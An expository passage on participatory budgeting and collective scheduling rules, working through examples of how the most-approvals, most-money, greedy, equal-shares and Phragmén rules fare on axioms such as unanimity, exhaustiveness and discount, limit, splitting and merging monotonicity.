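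1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Find the projects whose supporters have enough money between them to pay the cost. Supporters split the cost equally, except that those who can't afford their part pay whatever they have left.
3. Fund the project with the lowest price per unit of satisfaction for supporters who pay a full part, and deduct the payments.
4. Repeat until no project's supporters can pay for it.

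Baychkov and colleagues compare the rules on an example with ten voters and a budget of 100, using the money measure:

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Votes × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | voters 1 to 6 | 390 |
| 2 | 60 | voters 1 to 5 | 300 |
| 3 | 40 | voters 1, 2, 3 and 7 | 160 |
| 4 | 20 | voters 6, 7 and 8 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | voters 9 and 10 | 40 |

The most-money rule funds projects 2 and 3, for a total of 460. The vote-order rule starts with project 1, has no room for 2 or 3, and adds project 4, for a total of 450.

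Under equal shares, each voter has 10 to spend. The supporters of project 1 have only 60 and those of project 2 only 50, so neither group can pay. The four supporters of project 3 have exactly 40 and spend it all. Voters 6 and 8 then pay for project 4, because voter 7 has nothing left, and voters 9 and 10 pay for project 5. The total is only 260. (The paper adds project 5 in a separate completion step, but its two supporters can already pay for it.)

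Voters 9 and 10 make up a fifth of the electorate and agree on a project that costs a fifth of the budget, yet the other two rules leave them with nothing. The axiom *extended justified representation up to one project* protects them. It applies to any group whose members all approve a set of projects that costs no more than the group's share of the budget. It requires that either the outcome includes that whole set, or at least one member needs just one more approved project to be better off than with the set. Equal shares always satisfies this axiom for the measure it uses. The choice of measure still matters because some profiles have no outcome that satisfies both the count version and the money version, according to a result Rey and Maly cite.

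### When every voter approves a project

For sets of projects, unanimity requires a rule to fund every project that all voters approve, if the budget can cover them all. When all projects cost the same, both maximising rules satisfy it, because no other project has as many votes.

Now let the budget be 4 and let project *u* cost 4, with the approval of all ten voters. Four other projects cost 1 each and have three votes each. These are the totals:

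| Outcome | Count | Money |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | 10 | **40** |
| The four small projects | **12** | 12 |

The most-money rule funds *u*, but the most-approvals rule funds the four small projects. To replace them under the most-approvals rule, *u* would need at least 12 votes, the total for all four, and there are only ten voters.

Whether this is a bad result depends on who supports the small projects. Suppose first that two voters approve two of them each and the other eight approve one each. If value is measured by count, the small projects are at least as good as *u* for everybody and better for two voters. Outcome efficiency therefore rules out *u*, but unanimity requires it, so no rule can satisfy both axioms under this measure. If value is measured by money, the axioms don't conflict here, because *u* is worth 4 to every voter and the small projects are worth only 1 or 2.

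Suppose instead that the same three voters approve all four small projects and the other seven approve only *u*. The approval totals are the same, so the most-approvals rule still funds the small projects, but now seven voters get nothing they approved.

Respecting unanimity can lower satisfaction by count without limit. Suppose the budget is 100 and all ten voters approve *u*, which costs 100. There are also a hundred projects that cost 1 each, and each has nine votes. Funding *u* scores 10, while funding the small projects scores 900.

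The most-money rule also violates unanimity, but it does so by rejecting cheap projects that every voter supports. Suppose the budget is 4, project *w* costs 1 and has all ten votes, and project *x* costs 4 and has nine. The budget can't cover both. Project *x* scores 4 × 9 = 36 and *w* scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the rule funds *x*.

The vote-order rule avoids both failures because it takes projects with every vote first. Equal shares also avoids them if it uses the money measure. A project that everyone supports then has the lowest price per unit of satisfaction, and everyone pays the same amount for it, so the voters can go on to buy the other unanimous projects. With the count measure, equal shares can fail. In the first version of the example with *u*, each voter has 0.4. The supporters of a small project pay a third each, less than the 0.4 each needed for *u*, so the rule buys the small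 project first. The voters can then no longer afford *u*.

### Replacing a project with a cheaper one

Under the most-approvals rule, unanimous support protects a project from more expensive rivals. Suppose *y* costs no more than *x* and has all of *x*'s supporters plus at least one more. A set that includes *x* but not *y* can't be optimal, because replacing *x* with *y* would stay within the budget and increase the total approvals. The rule can therefore leave out a unanimously supported project only if that project costs more than every funded project without unanimous support.

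This resembles the result for length-weighted Kemeny, which respects every unanimous preference for putting a shorter task first. In both cases, the exchange frees time or money.

The argument fails for the most-money rule, because a vote for a cheaper project adds less to the score. Suppose the budget is 3. Project *x* costs 3 and has three supporters, while *y* costs 2 and is supported by the same three voters and one more. The rule funds *x*, which scores 3 × 3 = 9, instead of *y*, which scores 2 × 4 = 8.

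A similar difference arises when a project can be funded at several levels, such as a playground with basic or better equipment, and voters give a range of acceptable amounts. In *Participatory Budgeting With Multiple Degrees of Projects And Ranged Approval Votes* (2023), Gogulapati Sreedurga shows that maximising by count satisfies a unanimity axiom for these ranges, while maximising by money does not.

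### Efficient outcomes and unspent money

A rule that maximises total satisfaction satisfies outcome efficiency under the same measure of satisfaction, as it does for schedules. Greedy rules do not always satisfy it. If we remove three of the four small projects from the example with *u*, the remaining one has three votes per unit of cost and *u* has 2.5. The count-based greedy rule therefore funds the small project, which leaves too little money for *u*. Three voters get one approved project and seven get none, whereas funding *u* would have given all ten voters one.

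The vote-order rule can also be inefficient, at least when votes are tied. Suppose all voters approve three projects that cost 6, 5 and 5, and the budget is 10. If a tie-break puts the first project on top, the rule spends 6 and stops. Funding the other two instead would have used the whole budget.

Baychkov and colleagues show that a greedy rule always achieves at least this share of the largest possible total:

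1 − (cost of the most expensive project / budget)

In the five-project example, this guarantees 35%, but the vote-order rule reaches 98%. It guarantees nothing when one project can cost the entire budget, as *u* does. An organiser can raise the guarantee by capping the cost of a single project. *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (Baychkov, Brill and Utke, 2026) studies rules that combine several methods. If a greedy rule controls part of the budget, the outcome is efficient up to one project relative to that part.

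*Exhaustiveness*, a weaker requirement than efficiency, means that the outcome does not leave out a project that the remaining money could pay for. An outcome that is efficient by either measure is always exhaustive, apart from projects that nobody approves. An exhaustive outcome can be inefficient, as the greedy outcome that shuts out *u* is. The maximising and greedy rules are all exhaustive.

Exhaustiveness depends on the assumption that an extra project never hurts. Faliszewski and Talmon mention measuring a voter's satisfaction by the cost of the cheapest approved project in the outcome. If a voter approves projects that cost 1 and 2, funding only the second gives a satisfaction of 2, and adding the first lowers it to 1. A rule that maximises this measure can therefore leave money unspent even when it would cover another project.

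Equal shares is not exhaustive even with the usual measures. Here is an example with four voters and a budget of 10:

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10 | voters 1 and 2 |
| *y* | 1 | voter 3 |
| *z* | 9 | voter 4 |

Each voter has 2.5. Voter 3 can buy *y*, but nobody else can buy anything, so the method funds *y* and leaves 9 unspent. The outcome is also inefficient, because the city could add *z* without taking anything from anyone.

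### Why proportional rules leave money over

Equal shares leaves money unspent because of *priceability*, which Peters and colleagues prove can conflict with exhaustiveness. An outcome is priceable if every voter can be given the same allowance so that voters pay only for funded projects they approve, their payments exactly cover the costs, and the supporters of an unfunded project together never have more than its cost left over.

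In the example above, the only exhaustive outcomes are *x* alone and *y* with *z*, and neither is priceable:

- If the city funds *x*, at least one of its two supporters pays 5 or more, so the allowance is at least 5. Voter 3 then has at least 5 left, which is more than the cost of *y*.
- If the city funds *y* and *z*, voter 4 pays 9, so the allowance is at least 9. Voters 1 and 2 then have at least 18 left between them, which is more than the cost of *x*.

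Peters and colleagues give two reasons to accept unspent money. The city can use it elsewhere or carry it over to the next vote, and the remaining projects arguably lack enough support to justify their cost. The second reason is convincing for *z*, which would spend 90% of the budget on one voter. It is much less convincing if nine of ten voters approve a project that costs the whole budget. Those nine control only 90% of the money, so equal shares funds nothing. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a variant to reduce such inefficiencies.

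Cities usually add a completion step. One option is to spend the remaining money greedily, which adds *z* in the example. Another is to rerun equal shares with larger and larger imaginary budgets, stopping before the outcome costs more than the real budget. This second option doesn't always use up the money. In the example, nothing changes until each voter has 5, when the supporters of *x* can pay for it. But *x* and *y* together cost 11, which is over the real budget, so the final outcome is *y* alone.

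Phragmén's sequential rule, another proportional method, gives all voters money at the same rate and funds a project as soon as its supporters can pay for it. It stops when the next purchase would exceed the budget. If all projects cost the same and the budget is a multiple of that cost, every purchase fits until the budget is spent, so the rule is exhaustive. It can fail to be exhaustive when costs differ, and in the example it also funds only *y*. Equal shares can fail to be exhaustive even when all projects cost the same.

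| Rule | Unanimity | Outcome efficiency | Exhaustiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | can fail | respected | respected |
| Most money | can fail | respected | respected |
| Greedy, by votes per euro | can fail | can fail | respected |
| Greedy, by votes | respected | can fail | respected |
| Equal shares, by count | can fail | can fail | can fail |
| Equal shares, by money | respected | can fail | can fail |
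| Phragmén's sequential rule | can fail | can fail | with equal costs |

The second column uses each rule's own measure, and either measure for Phragmén's rule. The table leaves out completion steps.

Even with greedy completion, proportional rules can give up much of the total satisfaction. For a budget of $1,000,000 and projects that cost between $10,000 and $30,000, Baychkov and colleagues prove that equal shares reaches at least 16% of the maximum. They also show that, by the money measure, no rule that gives groups the same protection can guarantee substantially more. These results describe the worst case, and proportional rules did much better in experiments that Baychkov and colleagues cite.

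Recent research mostly favours accepting this loss. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) proves that equal shares and Phragmén's rule give the same guarantee for the average satisfaction of groups that agree on a set of projects, and presents this as a reason to use them instead of the greedy rule. Piotr Skowron's *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) discusses stronger axioms that also protect groups whose members approve different projects. A computer can quickly check whether an outcome satisfies them.

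### What a ranking leaves unsaid

Ranked ballots contain more information than approvals, but they still don't show how voters compare sets of projects. Suppose a voter ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* third. The budget is 4, *a* costs 4 and the other two cost 2 each, so the city can fund either *a* or both *b* and *c*. With the same ranking, the voter could value the projects at 10, 2 and 1, which makes *a* better, or at 4, 3 and 2, which makes the pair better.

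*Participatory Budgeting* (Aziz and Shah, 2020) describes two ways to extend a voter's ranking of projects to sets of projects. Under *stochastic dominance*, one set is at least as good as another if, for every *k*, it contains at least as many of the voter's top *k* projects. The result holds for any project values that fit the ranking, provided a set's value is the sum of its projects' values. However, stochastic dominance can't compare *a*, the top project, with the pair ranked second and third, because *a* contains more of the top one and the pair contains more of the top three. The *lexicographic* extension compares the best projects first and looks further down only to break ties. It can always compare two sets, but it would choose *a* over any number of lower-ranked projects.

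Costs also make a voter's ranking ambiguous. A library might be worth 10 to a voter and cost 5, while a bench is worth 3 and costs 1. The voter would rank the library first by value but the bench first by value for money. Rey and Maly describe an experiment with 1,800 participants in which ranking by value for money took significantly longer than the other ballot formats.

### Axioms for ranked ballots with costs

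*Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (Sreedurga, 2024) converts rankings into approvals, then applies a rule for approval ballots. If there are no ties, the method approves projects from the top of each ranking down until the next one would exceed the budget.

Sreedurga proposes an axiom called *pro-affordability* for such rules. If a project wins, any cheaper project that every voter ranks at least as high must also win. A project wins if it belongs to at least one of the tied outcomes. The most-approvals rule satisfies this axiom by the replacement argument above, but the most-money rule does not. Suppose the budget is 4 and projects 1, 2, 3 and 4 cost 1, 3, 1 and 4. One voter ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 and two voters rank them 3, 4, 1, 2. The first voter then approves projects 1 and 2, and the other two approve only project 3. The most-money rule funds projects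 2 and 3, although project 1 is cheaper than project 2 and all three voters rank it higher. Under the most-approvals rule, the set of projects 1 and 3 ties with the set of projects 2 and 3, so project 1 also wins.

Some older axioms need little change. Sreedurga's version of neutrality swaps projects' costs along with their places on the ballots, much as the stronger form of equal-length neutrality swaps tasks' lengths. Both maximising rules satisfy this version. They also satisfy reinforcement, because each voter's approvals depend only on that voter's ranking, the costs and the budget, and the rules add up the scores.

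Proportionality is harder to define. Haris Aziz and Barton Lee proposed two axioms for groups that rank the same set of projects above all others. With strict rankings, they require the following:

- **Inclusion:** the outcome must not leave out a project from the set if the group's share of the budget covers it together with the funded projects from the set.
- **Comparison:** the funded projects from the set must cost at least as much as any part of the set that the group's share could pay for.

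Some outcome always satisfies the inclusion axiom, but the comparison axiom can be impossible to satisfy. An example from Sreedurga's thesis shows the problems with both axioms. Ten voters have a budget of 100. One voter ranks a project that costs 10 first and a library that costs 91 second. The other nine rank the library first and the cheaper project last. All other projects also cost 91.

The single voter's share is 10, so both axioms require the small project. Nothing else then fits, and the city spends 10 on a project that nine voters like least. This satisfies the inclusion axiom. It violates the comparison axiom, because all ten voters together could have paid 91 for the library, so no outcome satisfies that axiom here. (Sreedurga treats the small project as satisfying both, which overlooks the group of all voters.)

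Sreedurga instead proposes rules based on how much money goes to each voter's highest-ranked projects. If the organiser counts the top two places as satisfactory, the library wins, because nine voters rank it first and the tenth ranks it second. These rules lack the guarantee that a group can always decide how to spend its own share.

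## When an item gets shorter, cheaper, split or merged

Some axioms apply only to items that have sizes. They concern how the outcome changes when one item's size changes and the ballots stay the same. This happens when a contractor revises an estimate after the vote. It can also happen when residents decide how to price and package a proposal, although a lower price might then change some ballots too.

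### A task that becomes shorter

Durand and Pascual propose *length-reduction monotonicity*, which says that if one task becomes shorter and the order on each ballot stays the same, that task must not start later than before. The due dates still change, because every task that a voter placed after the shortened one now finishes earlier on that ballot.

Total deviation sometimes violated this axiom in the tests described earlier. Durand and Pascual also prove that it can fail, with an example in which task *p* takes ten days and tasks *x*, 1, 2 and 3 take one day each. There are 400 voters:

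| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| *x*, 2, 1, *p*, 3 | 101 |
| 3, 2, 1, *p*, *x* | 101 |
| 3, *p*, *x*, 1, 2 | 99 |
| 3, *p*, *x*, 2, 1 | 99 |

The schedules 3, *p*, *x*, 2, 1 and 3, *p*, *x*, 1, 2 tie for the lowest total deviation, 7,672, and *p* starts at time 1 in both. If *p* shrinks to one day, the best schedule is 3, 2, *x*, *p*, 1, with a deviation of 2,202, and *p* starts at time 3. Leaving *p* in second place would give 2,218.

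This happens because *x* can finish at its median preferred time of 12 only if eleven days of work come before it, which must include the long task *p*. Once *p* is shortened to one day, any two tasks can fill the time before *x*. Task 2 then takes second place and *p* moves to fourth, as 202 of the 400 voters want.

Here *p* finishes earlier, at time 4 instead of 11, so residents waiting for it have no reason to complain. But with the same ballots, *p* can finish later. If the other four tasks take ten days each and *p* shrinks from eleven days to ten, the best schedules change in the same way, and *p* finishes on day 40 instead of day 21.

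### Total tardiness

Total tardiness never violated the axiom in those tests, and Durand and Pascual's 2024 paper marks the question as unresolved. A small example constructed for this purpose settles it. Tasks *a* and *b* take 20 and 24 days, and task *t* shrinks from five days to three. Two voters submit *atb*, one submits *bta* and two submit *bat*. These are the total tardiness figures:

| Schedule | *t* takes 5 days | *t* takes 3 days |
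|---|---|---|
| *atb* | **75** | 69 |
| *bta* | 76 | **68** |
| *tba* | 83 | 69 |
| *tab* | 85 | 75 |
| *bat* | 116 | 116 |
| *abt* | 128 | 128 |

Shortening *t* delays its start from day 20 to day 24, so it finishes on day 27 instead of day 25. Total tardiness therefore violates the axiom, even with three tasks and five voters.

Both leading schedules put *t* in the middle, so shortening it lets the last task finish earlier. In *atb* the last task is *b*, which three voters wanted before *t*. Each of them saves two days, for a total of six. In *bta* the last task is *a*, which four voters wanted before *t*, so the total saving is eight. The rule therefore switches from *atb* to *bta*, and *t* starts later because *b* is longer than *a*.

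### Length-weighted Kemeny

The table in Durand and Pascual's 2024 paper also has a question mark for length-weighted Kemeny. Their earlier French abstract, *Ordonnancements collectifs* (2022), lists the variant that divides each pair's penalty by the combined length as satisfying the axiom, but gives no proof.

A weaker guarantee is easy to derive. Let task *t* have length *p*. For a schedule S, let E(S) count the cases in which S places *t* too early, meaning before a task that a voter wanted ahead of it. If three voters wanted *b* before *t* and S puts *t* first, that adds three. Each case adds *p* to the penalty, and no other part of the penalty depends on *p*:

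cost(S) = *p* × E(S) + R(S)

Let S be a best schedule at length *p*, and S′ a best schedule at a shorter length *q*. Then

- *p* × E(S) + R(S) ≤ *p* × E(S′) + R(S′)
- *q* × E(S′) + R(S′) ≤ *q* × E(S) + R(S)

Adding the two lines and cancelling R gives (*p* − *q*) × (E(S) − E(S′)) ≤ 0. Since *p* is greater than *q*, E(S′) is at least E(S). Shortening a task therefore never reduces the number of disagreements in which it comes too early.

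This guarantee does not determine when the task starts, because the count ignores the lengths of the tasks before it. Suppose 80 of 100 voters want a ten-day task *b* before *t*, and 60 want each of the one-day tasks *c* and *d* before *t*. The schedule *c, d, t, b* has 80 such disagreements and *b, t, c, d* has 120. The guarantee allows a change from the first schedule to the second, which would move the start of *t* from day 2 to day 10.

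Apart from ties, the axiom holds if the pairwise results among the *other* tasks contain no cycle. Let F be the set of tasks that run before *t* in a best schedule when *t* is long, and G the set that run before it when *t* is short. Suppose G contains tasks that F does not.

1. While *t* is long, adding this group to F cannot lower the penalty, because F is already best.
2. Adding the group to only those tasks that F and G share is no better. Without cycles, all tasks on the same side of *t* can take their cheapest order, while tasks on opposite sides have their order forced on them. With fewer tasks in front, the group joins fewer tasks and leaves more behind.
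3. Once *t* is short, moving the group ahead of it is even less useful, because *t* would delay the group by less.

Leaving the group behind *t* is therefore at least as good, so some best schedule has only tasks from F before *t*, and *t* starts no later. With three tasks, the other two cannot form a cycle, so the counterexample for total tardiness does not work here. If the other tasks form a cycle, step 2 can fail, and the question remains open.

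Length-based Borda and length-weighted Copeland both sort tasks by score, and shortening *t* cannot let another task overtake it under either rule. Under length-based Borda, a task's score depends on the tasks that come after it, so shortening *t* leaves its own score unchanged and can only lower the scores of others. Under length-weighted Copeland, shortening *t* means that it needs fewer votes to beat each rival and each rival needs more to beat it.

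| Rule | Does a shorter task start no later? |
|---|---|
| Total deviation | can fail |
| Total tardiness | can fail |
| Length-weighted Kemeny | in at least one best schedule if the other tasks have no cycle; otherwise open |
| Length-weighted Copeland | respected |
| Length-based Borda | respected |
| Total lateness | respected |

### Four axioms for budgets

Length-reduction monotonicity is modelled on an axiom for participatory budgeting. Faliszewski and Talmon define that axiom and three others:

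- **Discount monotonicity:** if a funded project becomes cheaper, it stays funded.
- **Limit monotonicity:** if the budget grows by one unit, every funded project stays funded. The axiom makes an exception when some project costs exactly the new budget, since that project was out of reach before.
- **Splitting monotonicity:** if a funded project is split into parts with the same total cost, and its supporters approve every part, at least one part is funded. The strong version requires all parts.
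- **Merging monotonicity:** if several funded projects have exactly the same supporters and become one project at their combined cost, that project is funded.

The next table covers six rules. "Most voters served" maximises the number of voters who get at least one project they approved.

| Rule | Discount | Limit | Splitting | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | respected | can fail | respected | can fail |
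| Most money | can fail | can fail | respected | respected |
| Most voters served | respected | can fail | respected | respected |
| Greedy, by votes per euro | respected | can fail | respected | can fail |
| Greedy, by votes × cost | can fail | can fail | can fail | respected |
| Greedy, by votes | respected | can fail | respected | respected |

The entries ignore ties, and "splitting" means the weaker version. The last row differs from Faliszewski and Talmon's table, which lists the vote-order rule twice, once as a greedy rule for the count and once as a per-euro rule for money. The table marks the first as failing merging and the second as failing discount, but both descriptions give the same rule, as explained earlier. A project's place in the queue depends only on its votes, so neither a discount nor a merger of projects with the same supporters can push it back.

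### When a lower price loses the vote

Under the most-money rule, a project can lose its funding because its price falls. Suppose the budget is 3, project *p* costs 3 and has five supporters, and project *q* costs 2 and has six. The city can't afford both, and *p* wins because it scores 3 × 5 = 15 while *q* scores 2 × 6 = 12. If the price of *p* falls to 2, the city still can't afford both, but *p* now scores 2 × 5 = 10 and loses to *q*.

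The project and its supporters haven't changed, but the rule uses price as a measure of benefit, so a lower price counts as a smaller benefit. Faliszewski and Talmon point out that proposers then have to think strategically about the price instead of trying to keep it low. In this example, *p* wins at any price above 2.4, so someone who could build it for 2 has a reason to ask for 3.

A discount can still make *p* lose when satisfaction grows more slowly than cost. If satisfaction is the square root of cost, *p* wins about 8.7 to 8.5 at full price but loses 7.1 to 8.5 after the discount.

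The most-approvals rule avoids this. A discount on *p* doesn't change any set's total approvals, and only sets containing *p* can become affordable, so no set without *p* can overtake the winner.

Equal shares satisfies discount monotonicity with either measure, before any completion step. If *p* gets cheaper, its supporters can still afford it, and their price per unit of satisfaction stays the same or falls, so the method selects *p* in the same round or an earlier one. With the money measure, equal shares avoids the defect of the most-money rule while still counting a large project for more than a small one.

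Faliszewski and Talmon's simulations show how strongly price can affect these rules. They placed 50 cheap and 50 expensive projects on a map, and each of 50 voters approved the ten nearest. The budget was 1,000, the cheap projects cost 10 each, and the price of the expensive ones varied. The most-approvals rule stopped funding expensive projects once they cost 30, while the most-money rule still funded them at 190.

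### Why a larger budget can drop a project

Suppose project *a* costs 3 and has five approvals, while *b* and *c* cost 2 each and have three approvals each. With a budget of 3, the city can afford only one project, so under the most-approvals rule it funds *a*. With a budget of 4, it can afford *b* and *c* together, and it funds them because they have six approvals in total and *a* has five. The larger budget causes *a* to lose its funding, even though *a* is the most popular project. No project costs exactly 4, so the exception does not apply.

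The most-money rule fails for a similar reason. The best way to fill a budget need not be part of the best way to fill a larger one. Faliszewski and Talmon give an example with a single voter who approves projects costing 2, 3, 3 and 5. With a budget of 6, the rule funds the two projects that cost 3, while with a budget of 7 it funds the ones that cost 2 and 5.

Greedy rules fail the axiom because they skip projects that don't fit the remaining budget. Suppose *a* costs 2 and has six votes, *c* costs 3 and has five, and *b* costs 2 and has three. With a budget of 4, both greedy rules based on votes fund *a*, skip *c* and fund *b*. With a budget of 5, they fund *a* and *c*, which leaves nothing for *b*. A rule that stopped at the first project it couldn't afford would satisfy the axiom, but with a budget of 4 it would leave 2 unspent, enough to pay for *b*.

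Limit monotonicity is the counterpart of *committee monotonicity*, which requires that electing one more member never removes anyone already elected. When all projects cost the same, a larger budget under the most-approvals rule just adds the next project on the list, so the rule can fail limit monotonicity only when costs differ.

The most-voters-served rule fails even when all projects cost the same. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 approve *a*, voters 4, 5 and 6 approve *c*, and voters 2, 3, 4 and 5 also approve *b*. If the city can fund only one project, the rule picks *b*, which serves four voters. If the city can fund two, the rule drops *b* and picks *a* and *c*, which together serve all six.

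### Splitting a project to win

A school renovation can go on the ballot as one project or as several, such as painting the interior, painting the exterior and buying furniture. Splitting and merging monotonicity concern whether the proposer can lose by choosing one form over the other. A rule that satisfies only one of them tends to reward proposers for splitting or merging projects.

The most-approvals rule satisfies splitting but not merging. Suppose a city has a budget of 2 and must choose between a playground with four supporters and a renovation with three, each costing 2. The playground wins. If the proposer divides the renovation into two halves that cost 1 each, and the same three voters approve both, the halves win with six approvals in total. The city then funds the whole renovation although the playground has more supporters, and merging the halves back into one project would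 make the renovation lose again.

The playground's supporters can respond by splitting their project too, which restores their lead at 8 to 6. If everyone split their projects into pieces that cost 1 each, the number of approved pieces would equal the money spent, and the most-approvals rule would become the most-money rule. The difference between the two rules therefore depends partly on how finely proposers split their projects.

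Under the greedy rule based on votes times cost, splitting a project is harmful instead. Suppose two projects each cost the whole budget of 3, one with six votes and one with five. The first wins by 18 to 15. If it is split into three equal parts, each part scores only 6, so the rule funds the second project, which uses up the budget.

The strong version of splitting monotonicity is harder to satisfy. Faliszewski and Talmon state that the most-money rule meets it, but projects *p* and *q* from the discount example are a counterexample. If *p*, which costs 3, is split into parts that cost 1 and 2, the rule funds the cheaper part together with *q*, for a total score of 5 + 12 = 17, because both parts of *p* together would score only 15. That may be a good result for a renovation, but if *p* is a bridge, the city has funded only a third of its cost and the bridge is left unfinished.

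### Dividing a task into phases

Tasks can also gain from being split. Suppose 60 of 100 voters want a nine-day task done before a one-day task. Total tardiness and length-weighted Kemeny both put the short task first, because that order causes 60 voter-days of delay and the opposite order causes 360.

Suppose the long task is divided into nine one-day phases, and every voter keeps the phases together in their ranking. Putting the short task first now delays nine tasks by one day each for 60 voters, a total of 540 voter-days. Putting the phases first still causes 360 voter-days of delay. The long task therefore wins, although its supporters and total length haven't changed.

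Whether this is manipulation depends on what the phases deliver. If each phase opens a new section of cycle path, residents wait for nine separate things, and the second calculation is right. If the phases are stages in building a swimming pool, nobody can swim until the last one is complete, and the first calculation is right. One way to remove the incentive to split is to multiply each task's delay by its length. The undivided nine-day task then also counts for 540 when it waits, but this restores majority rule for the pair.

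### Approval ballots and cumulative ballots

Splitting works so well with approval ballots because voters can approve one more project without reducing their support for the others. A supporter of the renovation gives it one vote if it is a single project and two if it is split in half. Rey and Maly's survey also covers *cumulative ballots*, on which each voter has a fixed number of points to distribute among the projects.

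Suppose each voter has 10 points and gives them all to one proposal, dividing them equally if it comes in two halves. In the playground example, the totals are these:

| Ballot | Playground | Renovation, whole | Renovation, two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 4 | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Cumulative | 40 | 30 | 15 + 15 = 30 |

A rule that maximises total points still funds the playground, so the proposer gains nothing by splitting. The same is true of a greedy rule based on points per euro, because each half has half the points and half the cost.

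A greedy rule based on points alone creates the opposite incentive. If the renovation had five supporters, it would have 50 points as a whole and would beat the playground. If it were split into two halves with 25 points each, both would rank below the playground and lose. Proposers would then want to combine small projects into large ones. Cumulative ballots therefore prevent gains from splitting only if the rule also accounts for cost and voters divide their points as the calculation assumes.

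### Which of these axioms are worth having?

Discount monotonicity has the strongest justification, because a city wants honest and low estimates and voters gain nothing when the same playground costs more. A rule can satisfy it and also satisfy unanimity for projects that all voters approve. The vote-order rule and equal shares by money satisfy both axioms, the most-approvals rule satisfies only discount monotonicity, and the most-money rule satisfies neither.

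For tasks, Durand and Pascual consider the corresponding axiom particularly meaningful when voters want everything done early. Total deviation violates it, but this matters less because that rule is meant for voters with preferred dates, who may not mind a later start. The violation by total tardiness matters more, since that rule is meant for voters who want early completion. A contractor would still find it hard to exploit, because padding an estimate helps only with particular ballots, which the contractor would have to know. Residents also care about when a task finishes, so a version of the axiom about finishing times would suit them better.

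Limit monotonicity is useful mainly when a city might find more money after announcing the winners. Residents promised project *a* will not accept losing it because the budget grew. The city can keep its promise by treating the extra money as a separate round, although in the example this leaves one unit unspent and gives five approvals instead of six. If the budget is final before the vote, the axiom benefits no one because no announced project can be lost this way.

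A project can even lose its funding when the budget grows without harming its supporters. Suppose four voters use equal shares by money. Project *y* costs 1 and only voter 1 approves it, while project *x* costs 6 and voters 1, 2 and 3 approve it. With a budget of 7, the supporters of *x* have 5.25 together, so the method funds only *y*. With a budget of 8, they have exactly 6 and buy *x*, so voter 1 has no money left for *y*. Measured by money, voter 1's satisfaction rises from 1 to 6.

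Splitting and merging matter most where residents write their own proposals. A city can reduce the problem before the vote by requiring each proposal to be the smallest project that is useful on its own. Residents could then propose three classrooms separately, but not half a bridge. This rule also makes the assumption behind the splitting axiom more realistic, since voters who want a bridge have no reason to approve half of one.
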